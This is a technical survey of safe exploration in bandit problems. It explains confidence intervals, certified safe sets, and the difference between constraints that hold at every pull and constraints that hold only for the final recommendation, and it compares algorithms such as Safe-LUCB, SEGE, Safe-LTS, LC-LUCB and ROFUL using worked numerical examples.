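# Safe exploration in bandits: constraints that hold during learning or only for the final recommendation

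## Bandits with an unknown constraint: the setting and the tools

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly tries one option from a set and observes a noisy result for that option only. In safe exploration, some options break a constraint, such as a limit on a drug's side effects, and the learner does not know at the start which ones do. The constraint may apply to every trial, or only to the option that the learner recommends at the end. Algorithms for both cases share one model and one statistical tool, the confidence interval around an estimate of the constrained quantity.

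### Arms, pulls and rewards

William R. Thompson introduced bandit problems in 1933 with medical trials in mind. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace the name to the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied how mice, and then people, choose between two uncertain options. The people played a machine with two levers, similar to a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", which is why an option is called an arm and a trial is called a pull.

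Suppose that a player has pulled each arm five times. The left arm paid $10 twice and the right arm once, so the averages are $4 and $2, and ten pulls remain. The left arm may be better, or the right arm may have had bad luck. The player can find out only by pulling the right arm more, and those pulls cost money if the left arm is better.

In the multi-armed bandit, each arm has an unknown mean reward, and a pull returns that mean plus random noise η. Most of the theory assumes that the noise is R-sub-Gaussian, which means that for every real number s, the expectation of exp(sη) is at most exp(s²R²/2), whatever happened in earlier pulls. The probability of a large error then shrinks at least roughly as fast as under a normal distribution with variance R². Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári note in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* that the condition covers zero-mean normal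 noise with variance at most R² and any zero-mean noise confined to an interval of length 2R.

In a linear bandit, each arm has a known feature vector x with d entries, and its mean reward is θᵀx, where the reward parameter θ is unknown and common to all arms. Jamieson and Jain (2026) note in *Interactive Machine Learning* that pulling one arm therefore gives information about others, unlike in the plain multi-armed bandit. The set of all arms, called the action set, can even be infinite, because the learner has only d numbers to estimate. The multi-armed bandit is the special case in which the arms are the standard basis vectors (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on, so every formula below covers it too.

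### The cost and the threshold

Each arm x also has a mean cost φᵀx, where the parameter φ is unknown. An arm is safe if its mean cost is at most a given threshold c. The best safe arm, x⋆, has the highest θᵀx among the safe arms. The margin of any arm, safe or unsafe, is the distance between its mean cost and c.

An arm violates the constraint only if its mean is above c, so a single noisy reading on either side of c is not enough to tell whether the arm is safe. The constraint also applies to each arm separately. In a "knapsack" bandit, by contrast, every pull uses up part of a shared resource, so the permitted arms depend on how much the learner has already used.

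Papers differ in what the learner observes after each pull. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) treats both parameters as unknown, and each pull returns a reward signal and a cost signal. One of its examples is a drug that relieves a symptom but may have too many side effects. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the reward is known and the learner observes only the cost. Its example is a manufacturer who wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of customers like. The manufacturer can calculate the calories from the recipe but has to test the cookie on customers to learn whether they like it. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019), one unknown vector and a known matrix B determine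 both the reward and the cost. The learner never observes the cost and has to infer it from the rewards.

### What counts as success

A learner that cares about every pull tries to keep its regret low. Over T pulls x₁, …, x_T the regret is

Regret(T) = Σₜ (θᵀx⋆ − θᵀxₜ),

the total mean reward lost against always pulling the best safe arm. As a minimum, Regret(T)/T should go to zero as T grows. Good algorithms do better and keep the total near the order of √T. Regret cannot enforce the constraint by itself, since an unsafe arm may have a higher reward than x⋆ and would then lower the sum. The constraint has to be a separate requirement.

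In best-arm identification, the learner decides when to stop and then returns one arm, which must be the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ chosen beforehand. Algorithms are judged by their sample complexity, the number of pulls before stopping, and the rewards collected along the way do not matter. With a constraint, "best" means best among the safe arms.

Jamieson and Jain describe identification and regret minimisation as related but at odds, and illustrate this with a two-armed example that has no cost. With noise R = 1 and mean rewards that differ by Δ, an algorithm that pulls each arm 8Δ⁻² log(4/δ) times and returns the arm with the higher average is right with probability at least 1 − δ. For Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes 3,506 pulls of each arm. Identification counts all 7,012 pulls equally. Regret counts only the pulls of the worse arm, a loss of about 351 here.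 Minimising regret therefore favours moving away from that arm early, which leaves its mean poorly known.

### The confidence interval

After t pulls x₁, …, xₜ with observed costs y₁, …, yₜ, the least-squares estimate of φ is the vector that minimises the sum of squared errors between predicted and observed costs. It equals

φ̂ = V⁻¹ Σₛ xₛyₛ, with V = Σₛ xₛxₛᵀ.

V is the design matrix. It depends on which arms the learner pulled and not on the results, and it measures how much the learner has learned in each direction. Substituting yₛ = φᵀxₛ + ηₛ gives the error in the estimated cost of any arm x:

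φ̂ᵀx − φᵀx = Σₛ aₛηₛ, with aₛ = xᵀV⁻¹xₛ.

If the learner fixed all its pulls in advance, the weights aₛ are constants and the error is a weighted sum of independent noise terms. The squares of the weights add up to xᵀV⁻¹x, so the error behaves like noise of size R√(xᵀV⁻¹x). For a finite action set with K arms this yields an interval that holds for all of them at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

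φᵀx lies within φ̂ᵀx ± β√(xᵀV⁻¹x), with β = R√(2 log(2K/δ)).

The square root is the norm of x with respect to V⁻¹, written ‖x‖_{V⁻¹}. In the multi-armed case, V is a diagonal matrix of pull counts, so the half-width for an arm with N pulls is β/√N. If θ is also unknown, the learner uses the same V to compute an estimate θ̂ from the observed rewards, and divides δ between the two sets of intervals.

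An example shows how the direction of the pulls matters. It has three arms in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and uses β = 3, close to the 3.09 that the formula gives for K = 3, R = 1 and δ = 0.05. The learner pulls (1, 0) 900 times and (0, 1) 100 times, so V has 900 and 100 on its diagonal. The estimate is φ̂ = (0.42, 0.30). The learner then pulls (1, 0) another 2,700 times, and we assume the estimate does not change, to keep the comparison simple.

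| Arm | Estimated cost | Interval after 900 + 100 pulls | Interval after 3,600 + 100 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.52 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.00 to 0.60 | 0.00 to 0.60 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.492 | 0.245 to 0.739 | 0.250 to 0.734 |

Pulling the arm (1, 0) four times as often halves the width of its interval. The orthogonal arm's interval doesn't change, and the slanted arm's interval barely shrinks, because nearly all of its uncertainty comes from its second coordinate.

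### The certified safe set

Let the threshold in the example be c = 0.5. After the first 1,000 pulls all three estimates are below it, yet no interval is. After the extra 2,700 pulls the whole interval of (1, 0) lies below 0.5, and the learner can treat that arm as safe. The general rule uses the upper end of the interval. The certified safe set contains every arm x with

φ̂ᵀx + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x) ≤ c.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals all contain the true constraint values, so every arm in this set is safe and every arm whose interval lies entirely above c is unsafe. An arm whose interval contains c remains undecided.

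Amani and colleagues instead use a confidence set of parameter vectors, an ellipsoid around the estimate, and certify an arm if it would be safe under every vector in the ellipsoid. The highest cost of x over the ellipsoid is φ̂ᵀx + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x), so when their matrix B is the identity, the two definitions agree.

The certified set is conservative. In the example, (0, 1) has the lowest estimated cost of the three arms but still fails the test because there have been too few pulls in its direction. Another 125 pulls of (0, 1) would lower the upper end of its confidence interval to 0.5 if the estimate held. A learner that has to be safe at every pull is not allowed to make those pulls, because the arm is not yet certified.

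The time needed to certify a safe arm depends on its margin. If the intervals hold, the estimate exceeds the true cost by at most the half-width, so the upper end exceeds the true cost by at most twice the half-width. A safe arm is therefore certain to be in the set once its half-width is at most half its margin. If the learner estimates an arm from its own pulls alone, this takes 4β²/margin² pulls. With β = 3, that is 900 pulls for a margin of 0.2 and 90,000 for a margin of 0.02. An arm exactly at the threshold has no such guarantee, however many times it is pulled. In a continuous action set, the best safe arm is often at the threshold, since otherwise an arm with slightly higher cost would have given more reward. The best safe arm x⋆ may therefore be missing from the certified set, which Amani and colleagues name as a key difference from the analysis of ordinary linear bandits.

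### Why adaptive pulls need wider intervals

The interval above relied on weights aₛ that do not depend on the noise. This condition fails when a learner uses its past results to choose the next arm, because V and the weights then depend on earlier noise. According to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, several earlier authors made mistakes because they overlooked this dependence.

The damage can be large, as a short construction based on the hint to an exercise by Lattimore and Szepesvári shows. The d arms are the standard basis vectors, all with true cost zero and normal noise of variance 1. The learner pulls each arm once, then pulls only the arms with negative readings again, enough times to make their errors negligible. About half the arms keep a positive error, 0.8 on average. The estimated cost of x = (1, 1, …, 1) is the sum of the estimates for the individual arms, so its error is about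 0.4d, while √(xᵀV⁻¹x) is only about √(d/2). For d = 100, the error is 5.6 times √(xᵀV⁻¹x), but the interval with β = 3 allows for only 3 times. This ratio grows like √d, whereas under a fixed plan it would typically be around 1 in any dimension.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove an interval that survives every such strategy. They require known bounds S on the length of φ and L on the length of every arm, and they add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to V, which also makes it invertible from the start. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all arms and all t at once, the interval φ̂ᵀx ± β√(xᵀV⁻¹x) then holds with

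β = R√(d log((1 + tL²/λ)/δ)) + S√λ.

The proof bounds the accumulated noise Z = Σₛ ηₛxₛ in all directions at once. For a fixed direction u, and with R = 1, the quantity exp(uᵀZ − ½ Σₛ(uᵀxₛ)²) has expectation at most 1 even under adaptive pulls, because the learner chooses each arm before that pull's noise is drawn. Averaging over normally distributed directions u gives a single quantity, again with expectation at most 1, that controls the length of Z in the norm of V⁻¹. The resulting bound contains log det V, the sum of the logarithms of V's d eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue can grow with t, which gives the factor d under the root.

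Lindner and colleagues put the loss from adaptive sampling at a factor of √d relative to a fixed plan. With d = 20, 10,000 pulls, δ = 0.05 and R, S, L and λ all equal to 1, β is 16.6 for the adaptive learner and 4.6 for a fixed plan with 1,000 arms. Half-widths shrink with the square root of the number of pulls, so the adaptive learner needs about 13 times as many pulls for the same precision.

The advantage of a fixed plan comes from needing estimates for only a limited number of arms. Its β contains log K, so the advantage disappears if the number of arms grows exponentially with d. A fixed plan also doesn't avoid the dependence on dimension when the whole vector φ must be estimated. In another exercise in Lattimore and Szepesvári, every basis vector is pulled equally often, and the expected squared error of the estimate, measured in the norm of V, is still d.

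Adaptivity also widens confidence intervals much less when arms share no information. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, derive adaptive intervals for the plain multi-armed bandit without a √d factor. For 20 arms with 100 pulls each, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.42, compared with 0.37 under a fixed plan. Errors from different arms cannot combine, because each arm's estimate uses only that arm's pulls.

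A learner in a linear bandit can react to its results and still keep the narrower intervals if it works in phases. It chooses all the pulls of a phase before the phase begins, and at the end computes its estimate from that phase's data alone. The plan is fixed within the phase, so the weights are again constants. Lattimore and Szepesvári use this method for linear bandits with finitely many arms, and they use the data from a finished phase only to decide which arms to keep.

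## Safe at every pull or safe only at the recommendation

A learner may pull arms outside the certified safe set if the constraint applies only to the recommendation, but not if it applies to every pull.

### The two requirements

Let τ be the number of pulls before the learner stops, and x̂ the arm it returns. The every-pull constraint is

P(φᵀxₜ ≤ c for every t ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

and the recommendation-only constraint is

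P(φᵀx̂ ≤ c) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the noise and any random choices by the algorithm. Each condition must hold for every φ that the assumptions permit. An algorithm that starts with an untested arm therefore fails the every-pull constraint even if the arm turns out to be safe, because another permitted φ would make it unsafe.

Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, call an algorithm δ-safe if it meets the every-pull constraint, δ-PAC if it returns the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ, and δ-PAC Safe if it does both. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", although this definition requires the exact best arm. Each property can fail with probability up to δ, so both hold in the same run with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023), in *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*,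 set the two confidence levels separately and accept any safe arm whose reward is within a chosen ε of the best one.

Lindner and colleagues split the problem into a learning phase, in which the learner may pull any arm, and a recommendation, which has to be safe. The learner must return x⋆, the best safe arm, with high probability, which satisfies the recommendation-only constraint. But a learner that knows a safe starting arm could also satisfy this constraint by returning that arm without pulling any arms, even if another safe arm has a higher reward. A recommendation-only constraint is therefore useful only together with a requirement on the reward.

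The strength of the every-pull constraint depends on whether δ applies to each pull or to the whole run. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) defines safety separately for each pull t, with risk level δₜ. If every δₜ is 0.05, a run of 1,000 pulls may contain 50 unsafe ones on average. If δ = 0.05 applies to the whole run, at least 95% of runs contain no unsafe pulls, but the remaining runs may contain any number. The per-pull guarantee implies the whole-run guarantee when the risk levels add up to at most δ, for example when δₜ = δ/T for T pulls.

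### Why neither guarantee implies the other

A test problem from Lindner and colleagues shows both failures. Its ten-dimensional version has eleven arms and a cost threshold of 1. Nine arms are the basis vectors of the first nine dimensions, with reward 0 and cost 0. The other two point in the tenth direction with lengths 0.95 and 1.05, and each has reward and cost equal to its length. The shorter one is therefore the best safe arm, and the longer one is unsafe. The learner knows all the rewards but none of the costs.

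Suppose the learner must respect the constraint at every pull and also knows that the first basis vector is safe. Pulling that arm forever would reveal nothing about the tenth entry of φ. Even if the learner could certify all nine basis vectors, it would still know nothing about the costs of the two arms in the tenth direction. It never breaks the constraint, but it returns an arm with reward 0 when an arm with reward 0.95 was available.

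Lindner and colleagues observed this in their experiments. They adapted existing regret algorithms to make some random pulls to find a first certified arm, then always choose the highest-reward arm from the certified set. The method got stuck in every environment except one they had built for it, where the safe arms sit next to each other on a line.

Now suppose the learner may break the constraint while learning, and pulls each of the eleven arms 27 times. With noise R = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the fixed-plan interval from the previous section is narrow enough to certify that the arm of length 0.95 is safe and rule out the arm of length 1.05. The learner returns the best safe arm with probability at least 95% after 297 pulls, 27 of them unsafe. The number of pulls needed depends on the problem, but in general the learner can keep pulling arms at random until the intervals determine the best safe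 arm, which also gives the correct answer with high probability.

The definition of δ-safe covers only the arms that an algorithm pulls, so a δ-safe algorithm could return an unsafe arm that it never tried. Returning only arms from the certified safe set extends the guarantee to the returned arm.

### Combining a goal with a constraint

The goal of learning is a separate choice from the constraint. The goal may be to keep regret low or to identify the best safe arm. When the goal is to identify the best safe arm, the constraint can apply to every pull or only to the final recommendation.

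| Goal | Every pull must be safe | Only the recommendation must be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Low regret | Amani and colleagues; Pacchiano and colleagues | No natural meaning |
| Best-arm identification | Wang and colleagues; Shang and colleagues | Lindner and colleagues |

Regret does not suit a recommendation-only constraint because it counts the reward of every pull. Each pull is already a use of the arm, so there is no later deployment for the constraint to protect. Pulling unsafe arms with high rewards would also lower the regret. If the best safe arm has reward 0.6 and an unsafe arm has reward 0.9, then 1,000 pulls of the unsafe arm give a regret of −300 relative to the best safe arm.

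One could treat the first n pulls as a trial exempt from the constraint. If their rewards don't count either, the trial is an identification problem, and all later pulls have to be safe. If their rewards do count, the learner again gains from pulling unsafe arms, unless the problem also penalizes or limits violations.

The papers in the table differ in more than the goal and the constraint, so comparisons between them need some care. Lindner and colleagues list three ways their problem differs from that of Amani and colleagues: they know the reward, want to identify an arm, and allow violations during learning. Wang and colleagues also want to identify an arm, but they have to learn the reward, and their action set has a separate adjustable dose for each drug. If one algorithm needs fewer pulls than another, being allowed to violate the constraint may be only part of the reason.

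### Other constraints on cost

Both requirements limit the mean cost of individual arms. Several related problems constrain other quantities, and an algorithm designed for one of them may give no safety guarantee in another.

Pacchiano and colleagues also study a learner that chooses its arm at random and has to keep only the average cost of that random choice below the threshold. If πₜ is the distribution from which it draws the arm in round t, the constraint is

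E[φᵀx] ≤ c for x drawn from πₜ, in every round t.

With c = 0.5, the learner may toss a fair coin to choose between an arm of cost 0.2 and an arm of cost 0.8. The average cost is exactly 0.5, so the constraint holds in every round, yet about half of all pulls are unsafe. The stated reason for the relaxation is that a constraint on every arm often makes the learner overly conservative. Randomising also makes the problem solvable in the plain multi-armed bandit, where pulls of the safe arm reveal nothing about the others. The relaxation suits a company that cares about its average cost per customer much better than it suits a doctor, because a patient who receives the unsafe treatment gains nothing from another patient's low cost.

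A constraint can also limit the total violation over time,

Σₜ max(0, φᵀxₜ − c).

These algorithms typically keep the total violation small compared with T, so the average violation per pull goes to zero. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), for example, has a bound of order √T plus a term for adversarial corruption. Ignoring constants and the corruption term, the bound for 10,000 pulls is 100, which allows 200 pulls that each exceed the threshold by 0.5. An even weaker version drops the maximum from the sum, so pulls below the threshold can offset pulls above it.

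The global budget of a knapsack bandit limits the total cost of all pulls. An arm with a high cost is acceptable if its reward is high enough, so no arm is safe or unsafe in itself.

### Staying close to a baseline reward

In a conservative bandit, the learner has a baseline arm with known mean reward r₀ and may not fall too far behind it. The original version applies to the total reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the condition

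Σₛ θᵀxₛ ≥ (1 − α) t r₀, with the sum over the first t pulls,

must hold at every time t, where α is the fraction of the baseline reward that the learner may give up. With r₀ = 1 and α = 0.1, a learner that has pulled the baseline arm 100 times can afford eleven pulls with reward 0, because 100 is still more than 0.9 × 111. It can save up reward and then spend it on risky arms.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) instead requires θᵀxₜ ≥ (1 − α)r₀ at each pull, which rules out all eleven of those pulls. Khezeli and Bitar use the same kind of constraint, with a fixed minimum reward below the baseline's. They show that this constraint implies the cumulative version if the minimum is (1 − α)r₀ and the risk levels add up to at most δ, because the sum is large enough when every term is.

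A minimum reward is easier to handle than a limit on a separate cost. The arm with the highest reward is at least as good as the baseline, so it always meets the constraint by a margin of at least αr₀. Enough exploration will therefore certify that it is safe. This is harder under a cost constraint, where the best safe arm often lies exactly on the threshold. Because the best arm always meets a baseline constraint, the constraint restricts only the learning, and applying it only to the final recommendation would add nothing to best-arm identification.

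### Limits on the realised cost

The every-pull constraint concerns an arm's mean cost, so a safe arm can still produce a result above the threshold. If a dose is safe on average, an individual patient may nevertheless have severe side effects. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, constrain the result itself. In their model, a patient has known features z, and the learner chooses a dose a between 0 and 1. The observed cost is

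C = g(a)(φᵀz + ξ),

where ξ is R-sub-Gaussian noise and g is a known, strictly increasing response curve with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. A higher dose raises both the mean cost and its variability. The requirement is P(C ≤ c) ≥ 1 − δ for each patient, and a dose satisfies it if

g(a)(φᵀz + R√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ c.

For a patient with φᵀz = 0.5, when R = 0.2, c = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the full dose has a mean cost of 0.5, so a constraint on the mean allows it. With normal noise, however, half of such patients would exceed the threshold. The constraint on the realised cost limits g(a) to 0.505. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.2, only about 0.7% of patients then exceed the threshold. This is well below the permitted 5% because the formula has to work for all sub-Gaussian noise.

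The learner does not know φ and has to replace φᵀz with an upper confidence bound, which adds a second probability of error, δ′. Dragazis and Pacchiano keep δ and δ′ separate because more data narrows the confidence interval around φᵀz but does not remove the variation between patients. The risk δ applies to each patient separately, so with δ = 0.05 a trial of 1,000 patients could have 50 results above the threshold.

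The model does not need to be given a safe starting arm, because a dose of zero has zero cost. The learner can start at a higher dose given bounds on the lengths of φ and z. With both bounds equal to 1, the example allows a first dose with g(a) = 0.34. These advantages depend on knowing the response curve and adjusting only a single dose, so they do not carry over to an arbitrary set of arms.

In the experiments, the algorithm exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limits only the expected cost. That method may still have met its own constraint, because the cost can exceed the threshold in some rounds while its mean stays below it. Dragazis and Pacchiano say a direct comparison is not entirely appropriate. Their real data come from batteries, not patients, with current as the dose and temperature as the cost.

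The regret bound leaves out part of the reward lost to this protection. It does not depend on δ, because regret is measured against an ideal learner that knows θ and φ but obeys the same constraint on realised costs. In the example, this ideal learner also stops at g(a) = 0.505, so the regret does not include the loss of about half the full dose's reward.

### Four cases

Wang and colleagues consider a trial that compares several drugs at adjustable doses. Each pull gives a dose to a patient, so the safety constraint applies to every pull. The goal is to identify the best drug, meaning the one with the greatest effect at its highest safe dose. Suppose the toxicity limit is 1, drug A has effect 2 and toxicity 1 per unit, and drug B has effect 3 and toxicity 3 per unit. A is safe up to one unit, with effect 2, while B is safe only up to a third of a unit, with effect 1. A is therefore the best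 drug, even though B is stronger per unit. The algorithm returns only the drug, so finding its highest safe dose takes further pulls after the trial.

The algorithm needs a known safe dose of each drug to start. In a more general version, where effect and toxicity rise with the dose but not necessarily linearly, it may also test doses whose toxicity exceeds the limit by up to a set tolerance. Some other work on dose-finding has no safety constraint during the trial. In the thresholding bandit, for example, the learner looks for the highest safe dose of a single drug and may test any dose without penalty. This model describes the statistical problem of locating the limit but leaves out the harm to a patient who receives too much.

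**Car controllers in a simulator.** A manufacturer wants the controller that reaches the destination fastest among those that people consider safe and comfortable. Lindner and colleagues assume that the trials take place in a simulation, where a dangerous controller injures nobody and only takes up the time of the people who judge it. Only the final recommendation therefore has to satisfy the constraint. The guarantee applies to the constraint as measured in the simulator, and it holds on the road only if people would judge the controller the same way there. If the manufacturer moved the trials to public roads, every pull would have to be safe.

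In Lindner and colleagues' cookie example, a manufacturer tests recipes on real customers, but the constraint applies only to the final recipe. A recipe is "unsafe" if more than 5% of customers dislike it, and a customer who dislikes a sample suffers no serious harm. The manufacturer wants to run as few tests as possible because they cost money. If the constraint limited allergic reactions instead, the mathematics could stay the same, but the constraint would have to cover every sample.

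**Power settings in a live telecom network.** A company wants to find the best way to distribute power over its base stations. It has a trial phase, and according to Shang and colleagues the overall cost during that phase is not essential as long as the company finds the best configuration, so the goal is identification. But customers still use the network during the trial and need a minimum quality of service, so the constraint applies to every pull. The learner starts with scaled-down settings known to be safe and raises the levels as it learns more. Without a separate trial phase, the company would also care about how well each setting it tries performs, so the goal would be low regret. The constraint would stay the same.

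## How regret-minimising algorithms stay safe at every pull

Many algorithms for unconstrained linear bandits keep regret low by being optimistic, which means pulling the arm with the highest upper confidence bound on its reward. The learner loses nothing if the arm is as good as its bound, and otherwise the pull narrows the confidence interval that made the arm look good. This argument holds only if the learner can choose x⋆. A learner that must be safe at every pull chooses only from the certified safe set, which may not contain x⋆, so it needs another way to keep regret low.

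### Random pulls first: Safe-LUCB

Amani and colleagues begin with a phase of random pulls. In their model, pulling x returns a noisy loss with mean μᵀx, which the learner tries to keep low. The learner knows the matrix B but does not observe the cost μᵀBx. In the notation used so far, θ = −μ and φ = Bᵀμ. The action set is convex and compact, with the origin in its interior, and c is positive.

Before the first pull, the learner knows only that the length of μ is at most S. The highest possible cost of arm x is therefore S‖Bx‖, so every arm with ‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S is safe. If B is the identity matrix, S = 1 and c = 0.5, these are the arms of length at most 0.5.

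The Safe-LUCB algorithm first makes T′ random pulls from this initial set. The pulls cover all directions, so every arm's interval narrows roughly like 1/√T′. In the second phase, the algorithm recomputes the certified safe set before each pull and chooses the arm in it with the lowest plausible loss.

The regret of a pull in the second phase has two parts. One comes from overestimating the reward of the pulled arm, and it adds up to order √T, as in an ordinary linear bandit. The other, which Amani and colleagues call the regret of safety, is positive when the reward of x⋆ exceeds the most optimistic estimate for every certified arm, which never happens without a constraint.

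If x⋆ has a positive safety margin and the learner knows the margin, the first phase can be made long enough to certify that x⋆ is safe. The required length T′ is proportional to β²/margin², which grows only logarithmically with T. The regret of safety then disappears, and the total regret is of order √T.

If x⋆ lies exactly on the boundary, the learner may never certify it. It then has to settle for a certified arm near x⋆ and loses an amount of order 1/√T′ at every later pull. Ignoring constants and the usual √T term, the regret is

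T′ + T/√T′.

The two terms balance at T′ = T^(2/3), so the regret is of order T^(2/3). Over a million pulls, a first phase of 10,000 pulls adds about 10,000 to the regret, and the later pulls add another 10,000. A first phase of 1,000 pulls would raise the regret from later pulls to about 32,000, while a first phase of 100,000 pulls would by itself add 100,000.

Knowing the margin helps mainly in long runs. For the example above in two dimensions, with random pulls of length 0.5, R = L = λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give a first phase of about 74,000 pulls in a run of a million if the margin is 0.2, and about 90,000 if x⋆ is on the boundary. In a run of a billion pulls, the first phase is about 100,000 pulls if the margin is 0.2 and about 10 million if x⋆ is on the boundary.

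The margin of an arm is rarely known before the learner finds that arm, so Amani and colleagues propose a variant that estimates a lower bound on the margin during the first phase and stops exploring once the phase is long enough for that bound. They do not prove a better regret bound for this variant, but in simulations its regret approached that of the version given the margin.

They also leave open whether any algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) in the boundary case. The later algorithms below reach √T without a known margin, but they observe the cost, so they do not settle this. Observing the cost matters when B rotates vectors, for example by turning every vector in the plane by 90 degrees. Pulling (1, 0) then reveals the first entry of μ, but the cost of (1, 0) is the second entry. A learner that doesn't observe the cost could pull (1, 0) forever without learning what it costs, and the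 random pulls prevent this.

### Less exploration with a minimum reward

Khezeli and Bitar also use random pulls, but they need only about √T of them. To explore under their minimum-reward constraint, their algorithm SEGE (Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation) mixes a safe arm x with a random arm u and pulls

(1 − ρ)x + ρu.

The share ρ is small enough that even the worst possible u cannot push the reward below the minimum. In the simulation, the action set is a disc of radius 1, the baseline reward is 2.24 and the minimum is 80% of that, which allows ρ = 0.224. At first x is the baseline arm. Later the algorithm replaces it with the arm that has the highest lower confidence bound on reward, if that bound is at least the baseline's guaranteed reward.

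Between these exploratory pulls, SEGE pulls the arm it currently estimates to be best, as long as that arm's lower bound is above the minimum. The action set is an ellipsoid, whose boundary curves smoothly away from the best arm, so a small error in the estimate causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. After about √T exploratory pulls, the squared error is of order 1/√T, and the total loss over T pulls is about √T. For a million pulls, this means about 1,000 exploratory pulls and a further loss of about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the boundary case of Safe-LUCB, the loss is proportional to the error itself, so the learner must explore longer.

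SEGE kept every pull above the minimum in all 250 simulated runs, while an algorithm designed for the cumulative baseline constraint fell below that minimum early on. SEGE explored more cautiously, so its regret rose faster at first, then grew more slowly as it pulled its estimated best arm more often.

### Making up for a missing best arm

Safe-LTS, by Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, has no separate exploration phase. The cost has its own parameter φ, and the learner observes a noisy cost after every pull. Thompson sampling explores by adding random noise to the estimated reward parameter. The algorithm draws

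θ̃ = θ̂ + βV^(−1/2)η,

where η is a random vector, and pulls the certified arm with the highest θ̃ᵀx. The noise is largest in the directions about which the learner knows least.

In the usual proof, the sampled reward of the chosen arm must reach the true reward of x⋆ with a fixed probability. This is harder when x⋆ is not certified, because the learner may have to choose a shorter arm. Moradipari and colleagues compensate by adding more noise. Without a constraint, the component of the noise η in any direction must exceed 1 with a fixed probability. In Safe-LTS, it must exceed 1 + 2LS/c, which is 5 if L = S = 1 and c = 0.5. Regret is of order d^(3/2)√T up to logarithms, as for ordinary linear Thompson sampling, but a small c makes the constant factor larger.

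Each step of Safe-LTS maximises a linear function over a convex set. Moradipari and colleagues describe this step as efficient, but Pacchiano and colleagues respond that it can still be intractable and point out that the experiments with Safe-LTS needed several approximations.

Their own algorithm, LC-LUCB (Linear Constraint Linear UCB), widens the reward intervals instead of adding noise. It starts from a safe arm x₀ with known cost c₀ and reward r₀, and all mean rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. The action set may change from pull to pull, provided that it always contains x₀ and is star-convex around it. The algorithm uses the ordinary cost intervals to certify arms, then chooses the certified arm with the highest upper bound on reward. For that upper bound, it multiplies the half-width of the reward interval by

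1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(c − c₀).

Suppose that x⋆ has reward 1 and that x₀ has reward 0.4 and slack 0.3, so the factor is 5. The confidence intervals for the reward and cost of x⋆ both have half-width 0.1. In the worst case, the best arm the learner can certify as safe between x₀ and x⋆ is a mixture of 60% x⋆ and 40% x₀, with reward 0.76. The mixture's half-width is about 0.06, so its estimated reward is at least 0.70. Widening the interval by the factor of 5 adds 0.30 to this estimate, so the upper bound is at least 1, the reward of x⋆. A different half-width would change the shortfall and the bonus in the same proportion, so the same factor works throughout learning.

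The chosen arm therefore always has an upper bound at least as high as the reward of x⋆, even if x⋆ is missing from the certified set. Its regret can be no larger than the gap between this upper bound and its true reward, and these gaps add up to order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(c − c₀))·d√T.

No step requires x⋆ to have a positive margin. The cost intervals have to stay at their ordinary width, because widening them too would shrink the certified set and increase the shortfall.

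### Choosing a direction before a length

The widening factor is fixed in advance and has to cover the worst case. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) avoids it by separating an arm's direction from its length. There, the action set is star-convex around the origin, all arms have length at most 1, and the best arm, x⋆, has positive reward. This makes x⋆ the longest safe arm in its direction, since a longer one would have a higher reward. The learner's main task is therefore to find the right direction.

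The ROFUL algorithm considers every arm that might be safe, meaning that the lower end of its cost interval is at most c. From these it selects the arm with the highest upper bound on reward, then shortens that arm until the upper end of its cost interval is also at most c, which certifies it as safe. Suppose c = 0.5 and the selected arm has a cost interval from 0.45 to 0.75. Shortening the arm to two thirds of its length gives an interval from 0.30 to 0.50, so the learner can pull it. As the intervals narrow, the algorithm has to shorten its arms less.

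ROFUL's regret is of order d√T/c, which depends on d and T in the same way as the regret of the fixed-widening approach. Hutchinson and colleagues compared ROFUL with a generic version of that approach, running 30 trials for each of two ranges of thresholds. ROFUL had lower average regret for thresholds between 0.25 and 1. For thresholds between 0.05 and 0.25, average regret was similar, but ROFUL's results varied more.

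The regret bound improves if the best direction is clearly better than the others. Let Δ be the difference in reward between x⋆ and the best safe arm in any other direction. If Δ is positive, ROFUL chooses a wrong direction at most about d²/(c²Δ²) times, up to logarithmic factors. A learner that knows Δ can therefore run ROFUL until it has pulled one direction more than this many times. It then keeps that direction and only has to learn the best length, which is a one-dimensional problem. The total regret is of order d²/(c²Δ) + √T/c, so the √T term no longer depends on the dimension. Hutchinson and colleagues show that the bound for the fixed-widening approach improves similarly.

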